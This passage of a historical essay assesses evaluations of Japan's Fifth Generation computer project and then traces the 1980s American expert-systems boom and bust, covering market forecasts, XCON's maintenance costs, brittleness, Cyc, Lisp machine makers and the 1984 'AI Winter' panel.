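The ministry's committee concluded that the project had opened a new generation of computing. Critics have since accused the committee of bias, and because it worked for MITI, it had an obvious reason to defend MITI's spending. Some of its judgements were generous, such as counting the knowledge-base machine as delivered because the PIMs had file systems. Its admissions deserve more trust than its praise. It acknowledged that ICOT had not built the promised interface and that many problems remained before anyone could build full-scale practical systems.

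The 1993 evaluation by Feigenbaum and Howard Shrobe is harder to dismiss as biased toward either side. They called the KL1 system excellent and found that the machines had reached the planned range of speed, but that the applications had never gone beyond demonstrations. Computer makers had become disenchanted because ICOT offered few programs that customers would find useful and relied on a language outside the mainstream. Feigenbaum had expected a partial success to give Japan a lead. His own evidence counted against that forecast, because Japan had partly succeeded without gaining one.

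Kahaner heard much the same from industry. When he and other visitors asked company officials how much the project had affected them, the polite answer was "not much". Carl Hewitt, an American computer scientist and a critic of logic programming, argued in *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009) that MITI's strategy backfired because Japanese companies refused to turn ICOT's hardware into products.

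Whether this amounts to failure depends partly on whether MITI wanted products at all. Körner and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the project, write that MITI started it to boost Japan's computer industry. Hewitt gives a similar account in *A historical perspective on developing foundations iInfo(TM) information systems* (2009), writing that MITI hoped to leapfrog the United States. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) argue in *Japan's technology policy* that making Japanese industry more competitive was never the goal, and that the government was paying for basic research to benefit the world. "Never" is too strong given the other accounts, but MITI could have wanted both a stronger industry and basic research. As the products failed to appear, its defenders had good reason to stress the research.

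Participants have tended to define the project's goal narrowly. Ueda (2018), in *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency*, describes the goal as developing the technology of parallel inference, and by that measure ICOT did well. Kahaner thought the impossibly high expectations had been Western. He was right about some of the American alarm, but early Japanese descriptions of the project had also raised expectations.

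Accounts of the project disagree much less about the people involved. Almost 200 Japanese researchers had worked at ICOT by 1992. About 75 foreign researchers from 12 countries had also taken part, though only seven of them had worked at ICOT for a year or more. The ministry's committee quotes Gilles Kahn of the French research institute INRIA as saying that Europeans had previously seen Japan's technology but not the faces of its researchers. Bibel thought this opening to foreign colleagues was extremely important for Japan's future in the field.

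Economists have given this part of the story some support. Odagiri, Nakamura and Shibuya (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, found that a temporary institute with borrowed staff had worked well in a country where researchers rarely changed employers. They considered the spread of knowledge beyond the project its most important benefit, but doubted that it could be a model for later projects. Garvey's complaint that Americans applied a double standard when they called the project a failure can be fair even if ICOT's machines had no market.

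In a recent retrospective, Tokyo Weekender concludes that the project failed to deliver artificial intelligence but credits it with 382 patents, 2,371 technical reports and memoranda, and a generation of trained computer scientists. It also suggests that ICOT's research helped inspire the parallel computing behind smartphones, search engines and modern AI. This last claim is doubtful, because today's AI chips mostly apply the same arithmetic to many numbers at once, while ICOT focused on irregular, symbolic work and treated regular numerical processing as a different problem.

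Machines now converse, translate and interpret pictures, as predicted in the early publicity. They do so with neural networks, which learn from vast numbers of examples, rather than by drawing inferences from rules that people wrote.

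## Expert systems: the forecasts and the market

While ICOT was building its machines, American companies were selling programs made of hand-written rules. These expert systems ran on ordinary computers or Lisp machines and did not require a parallel inference machine. Forecasts about expert systems are easier to check than those about the Fifth Generation project, because market analysts gave dates and sums of money.

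### What analysts expected by 1990

The market-research firm INPUT made one of the more careful forecasts in *Information Services Markets Artificial Intelligence 1985-1990* (1985). The forecast covered software and services but excluded robots, machine vision, speech recognition, and hardware sold without added software. INPUT estimated this market at $65 million in 1984 and expected it to reach $115 million in 1985, $200 million in 1986 and $885 million in 1990. Of the 1990 total, $455 million was for expert systems made for a particular use, $230 million for AI programming languages and tools for building expert systems, and $200 million for programs that let people question a database in everyday English.

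Other forecasts were much higher. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), an MIT thesis that draws on press archives and more than twenty interviews, collects several from 1986. Business Week reported one for expert systems alone, while Financial World, an investors' magazine, and Arthur D. Little, a consulting firm, each gave a figure for AI as a whole.

| Forecast | Market | 1985 estimate | 1990 forecast |
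|---|---|---|---|
| INPUT, 1985 | AI software and services | $115 million | $885 million |
| INPUT, 1985 | Expert systems, building tools and AI languages | $75 million | $685 million |
| Business Week, 1986 | Expert systems | $74 million | $800 million |
| Financial World, 1986 | AI | none | $2 billion |
| Arthur D. Little, 1986 | AI | none | $12 billion |

Phillips gives the industry's actual revenue as about $400 million, citing a Wall Street Journal article of July 1990. She doesn't say which year this covers or whether it includes hardware, and she warns that reputable magazines printed very different figures for the same year. If it is roughly right for 1990, Arthur D. Little's forecast was thirty times the actual figure, Financial World's five times, and INPUT's a little over twice. INPUT's forecast may have been further off, because it left out most hardware, and Lisp machines alone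 brought in about $200 million in 1986. Phillips has no 1990 total for expert systems on their own, so those two forecasts can't be judged fairly, although they started from almost the same estimate for 1985.

In 1985 INPUT told its clients that very few expert systems were in operation, that the software could cost $80,000 with another $30,000 for each user's workstation, and that trained specialists were scarce. It nevertheless headed its summary "A.I. market exploding". The first reason it gave for growth was the Fifth Generation project, which American industry saw as a threat. INPUT thought the press was too calm about Japan. It acknowledged that many articles had played down the Japanese effort, but said that "serious observers" remembered when Americans still made most of their own televisions and cars.

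### XCON and the cost of keeping it current

The industry's favourite success story was XCON, a program used by the computer maker Digital Equipment. A customer ordering one of Digital's VAX computers chose from a long list of parts, and someone had to check that the order was complete and work out how the parts fitted together. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote XCON, originally called R1, to do this with rules. According to a widely repeated estimate, it saved Digital $40 million over six years.

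Digital kept changing its products, so it had to keep changing XCON's rules. In the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), the transcript of a meeting of expert-systems pioneers, Feigenbaum put the cost of maintaining XCON at $2.7 million a year in 1987 dollars. If the $40 million in savings does not already allow for upkeep, maintenance on that scale would have used up about 40 per cent of it. XCON would still have been worth having because Digital had so many orders to check, but a company that made the same kind of decision less often could easily have lost money on such a program. INPUT had warned of this in 1985, noting that Digital ran a training programme and kept a skilled maintenance team for XCON and a related system.

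Another successful system also benefited from high volume. In 1986 American Express hired the software company Inference to build the Authorizer's Assistant, which helped staff decide whether to approve credit-card purchases. The first prototype had 520 rules and took six months to build. Phillips reports that productivity savings alone produced an internal rate of return (roughly the yearly return on the money invested) of 45 to 67 per cent.

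### Why the programs were brittle

Critics called expert systems brittle because they could match a specialist on the cases their rules covered but fail badly on a case just outside them. Under the earlier rule, if an engine with fuel in the tank turns over but does not start, the fault is in the ignition. If the owner of a petrol car has filled it with diesel by mistake, the program applies this rule and recommends testing the spark plugs, with the same confidence as in an ordinary case. A human mechanic might smell the fuel or ask where the driver last stopped, but the program contains no rule about the wrong fuel and no general information about what fuel is for.

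A programmer can add a rule about diesel, but nobody can list every such mistake in advance. The program lacks the common-sense knowledge that McCarthy had written about in 1983. Doug Lenat began MCC's Cyc project in 1984 to supply that knowledge. He said at another session of the Computer History Museum meeting that builders of expert systems kept finding that their programs lacked it, and gave the example that someone who owns a shirt also owns its buttons. In 1983 he had asked colleagues how many such rules a computer would need. Their answers came to about a million, and he expected to finish in less than ten years. By 2018 Cyc had about 25 million rules, had cost about $200 million, and was still growing.

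Specialists' own knowledge was also hard to collect. In 1987 Feigenbaum asked the head of Fujitsu Laboratories, an enthusiast for AI, what to tell Americans about the company's experience with expert systems. The answer was "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge."

### The losses of 1987 and 1988

Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference and the Carnegie Group led the American business. They mainly sold shells, which are expert systems without the rules, and expected customers to supply the rules. Investors were keen, and when Teknowledge went public in March 1986, it offered its shares at 81 times annual earnings.

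In 1987 and 1988 all four lost money and cut staff. Teknowledge lost $10 million in 1988 on revenue of $14 million, and merged with a company that sold computer systems to manufacturers. As of 1989, the Carnegie Group had never made a profit. Inference survived from 1988 to 1990 on its consulting work. IntelliCorp earned almost $1 million in 1989 on revenue of $22 million, but that was its last profitable year.

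Phillips found that most customers could not build a working system from a shell without a lot of help. The companies had to provide that help as consulting, where revenue grows only as fast as the staff. Their investors wanted products that the companies could copy and sell at almost no cost. INPUT had expected professional services to bring in $496 million of the $885 million it forecast for 1990, so careful readers of the forecast could have anticipated the need for consulting. Most shells were also written in Lisp, which few corporate programmers knew, and connected poorly with company databases. Cheaper rivals appeared too. IntelliCorp's shell cost $60,000, and by 1988 a small company was selling one for personal computers at $99. Then DARPA, which had paid for much of the early demand, cut its spending.

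Some of the failures had little to do with AI. Applied Expert Systems sold a financial-planning program whose main customer, an insurance company, used it in a business built on tax shelters. Changes to the tax laws ended that business, and the software company's annual revenue fell from $8–9 million to $2 million in a day. Peter Hart's company, Syntelligence, sold banks and insurers systems for judging risk, and closed in early 1991. Hart blamed the 1990 recession, and told the Computer History Museum meeting that hype and over-promising had nothing to do with it. As a founder, he had reason to prefer that explanation, but banks and insurers were cutting spending at the time, and his largest customer valued the software enough to buy it.

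### The end of the Lisp machine

A Lisp program tags each piece of data with its type. Checking the tags slowed ordinary computers down, so engineers at MIT designed a machine with hardware that checked them. Two companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., grew out of this work, and Texas Instruments and Xerox also entered the market. In 1986 Symbolics had 58 per cent of the market.

Lisp machines were excellent for writing complicated programs, with windows, a mouse and good debugging tools when most computers had none of these. But ordinary workstations were catching up, for the same reasons they later caught up with ICOT's machines, and Symbolics had to cut its price per machine from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years. Tom Knight, who helped design the MIT machine and joined Symbolics, still thought the company's computers made programmers much more productive than a Sun workstation did.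 But the Symbolics computers cost about twice as much, and by 1987 almost everyone who wanted a Lisp machine had one.

In 1983 Symbolics laid off a group of programmers who were working on Lisp for ordinary computers, and some of them founded a competitor, Lucid, to sell it. Lisp Machines Inc. filed for bankruptcy in April 1987, Texas Instruments stopped selling its machine in 1991, and Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in January 1993.

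### A forecast of winter

In August 1984, the month Pollack reported the Fifth Generation cuts, AI researchers met in Austin, Texas, and held a panel on whether expectations were too high. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records the discussion. Drew McDermott of Yale opened it with a worst case for the five years to 1989, a collapse that some people were already calling the "AI Winter".

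| Event in the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses because its self-driving vehicles fail | It ran for ten years, though DARPA cut its AI spending in the late 1980s |
| The Fifth Generation goes nowhere and Japan's government immediately leaves computing | The project entered its last phase in 1989, and MITI later paid for follow-on work |
| Every start-up fails | Some closed, but most of the firms Phillips studied survived in some form in 1999 |
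| Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and all other large companies lose interest | Xerox shut its AI spin-off in 1989 and Texas Instruments left the Lisp machine market in 1991, while other companies built systems in-house |
| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | Money became scarcer but did not run out |
| Researchers rename their projects | Many companies dropped the term "AI" |

McDermott said he did not think this scenario very likely, "nor even a milder version of it". He was right about the worst case, but a milder version did happen, and it reached the software companies well before his deadline. He was too pessimistic about how a failure of the Fifth Generation would look, since the Japanese government kept paying for the project after most of its public promises had been dropped.

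A man from a large company told the panel that his colleagues were already moving from the term "expert systems" to "knowledge systems" and trying to drop "AI" altogether, to keep expectations down.

Ron Ohlander of DARPA was more accurate about the companies, predicting a shake-out among both the machine makers and the expert-systems firms in the "not too distant future". But he was wrong about his own agency. He expected government funding to hold steady or grow, and when asked whether DARPA might abandon a field as it had abandoned speech research in the 1970s, he said there was no chance. Brian McCune, whose company did military work, recalled in 2018 a 1989 discussion about ending AI funding altogether. He said the funding continued because one logistics program had saved enough to pay for 25 years of AI research. His date may be wrong, since the logistics success that Phillips describes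 came with the Gulf War of 1990–91.

### Who raised the expectations

The panel disagreed about whether the press mattered. Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for Science magazine, accepted that coverage of AI was poor, but he blamed the differing interests of reporters and researchers more than deadlines or sensational headlines. Members of the public he had met wanted to know how computers would affect their children's schooling, their jobs and their privacy, while researchers wanted to talk about methods of reasoning. He advised researchers to work out what a good story about AI would contain before a reporter called.

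Roger Schank of Yale called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant" because, he said, people had assumed for twenty years that computers could already do what he was trying to make them do, whatever they read. He was afraid of big business, because large companies were setting up AI groups staffed by people who had read a book on the subject. When those groups disappointed, he predicted, the companies' presidents would complain to the Secretary of Defense. Schank included himself among those who had promised too much. Ten years earlier, a colleague had told him that his goals were too hard, and he had replied that he could reach them in ten years, but he had not done so.

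The first half of Schank's fear fits what happened, because companies did buy tools their staff could not use. But he dismissed the press too easily. Phillips found that articles in Fortune, Forbes and The Wall Street Journal had helped to interest investors, and she wrote that the press had in some respects "created and then destroyed" the industry. Her own evidence is more mixed. In January 1985 one article warned against repeating the hype of the 1950s, in February another reported that AI was out of favour with venture capitalists, and in August a third named it as a likely growth area. Of the 1986 forecasts she quotes for the size of the 1990 market, the lowest came from a magazine and the highest from Arthur D. Little, a consulting firm that had its own AI centre and stood to gain from the boom.

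Publicity brought the companies customers and money, so their executives did not try to calm anyone down. In 1987 the software company Palladian put up a billboard that listed the company's neighbourhood with the Garden of Eden, Plymouth Rock and Kitty Hawk among history's great beginnings. Palladian's president resigned that August, and the company closed in 1989.

Thirty years later the founders largely blamed themselves and their early customers. Feigenbaum said the first companies had suffered from "great hubris" about software that turned out to be easy to copy. Brad Allen of Inference told the Computer History Museum meeting that federal money had given them a false picture of demand. Inference was earning a million dollars a month soon after its product shipped, but the buyers were mostly organisations trying out something new, and many did not come back. Paul Harmon, who had published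 a newsletter on the industry, thought there had never been a large market for expert systems, though Lenat and others disagreed. Nobody in that session blamed reporters, but these are old memories, and several speakers were explaining their own failures. Ordinary customers seem to have been the least excited group. INPUT described them as sceptical in 1985, and John McDermott said he was often the one suggesting a more ambitious system.

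Phillips cites only one New York Times article on the industry, a report of 3 May 1984 that General Motors had paid $3 million for 11 per cent of Teknowledge. The headline, which described the purchase as a "little-noticed move", contained no forecast. That article and the passage about a "retrenchment" that the paper printed in 1988 are too little evidence to show that the Times did much either to raise investors' hopes or to restrain them.

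### Rules under other names

Although the companies failed, some of their methods survived. In the 1990s several sellers of expert systems moved into what they called business rules, software that applies a company's or a government's written procedures. Harmon said that Wells Fargo, an American bank, once had about 300 people working on such rules. Neuron Data, one of the surviving firms, went public in 2000, and its technology later passed to Fair Isaac, the company behind American credit scores. Feigenbaum remembered Oracle employees attending one of his tutorials in the mid-1980s and deciding by the afternoon coffee break that they could build the whole idea into their own database.

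The market figures are an incomplete measure of how useful the technology was, because a rule inside a database or a payroll program did not count as AI revenue. But these embedded rules fulfilled only part of the original forecast. Harmon pointed out that business rules mostly come from manuals, where someone has already written the knowledge down. The promise of the 1980s was to capture the judgement of experts who could not easily explain what they knew, and that remained difficult and expensive.

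Feigenbaum also explained why cheap personal computers could run so many of these programs. Good knowledge of a subject rules out most possibilities before the search begins, so the machine has little left to search. He said the companies had been "selling reasoning, not answers". The same could be said of the Fifth Generation project, whose planners had spent ten years making reasoning faster.
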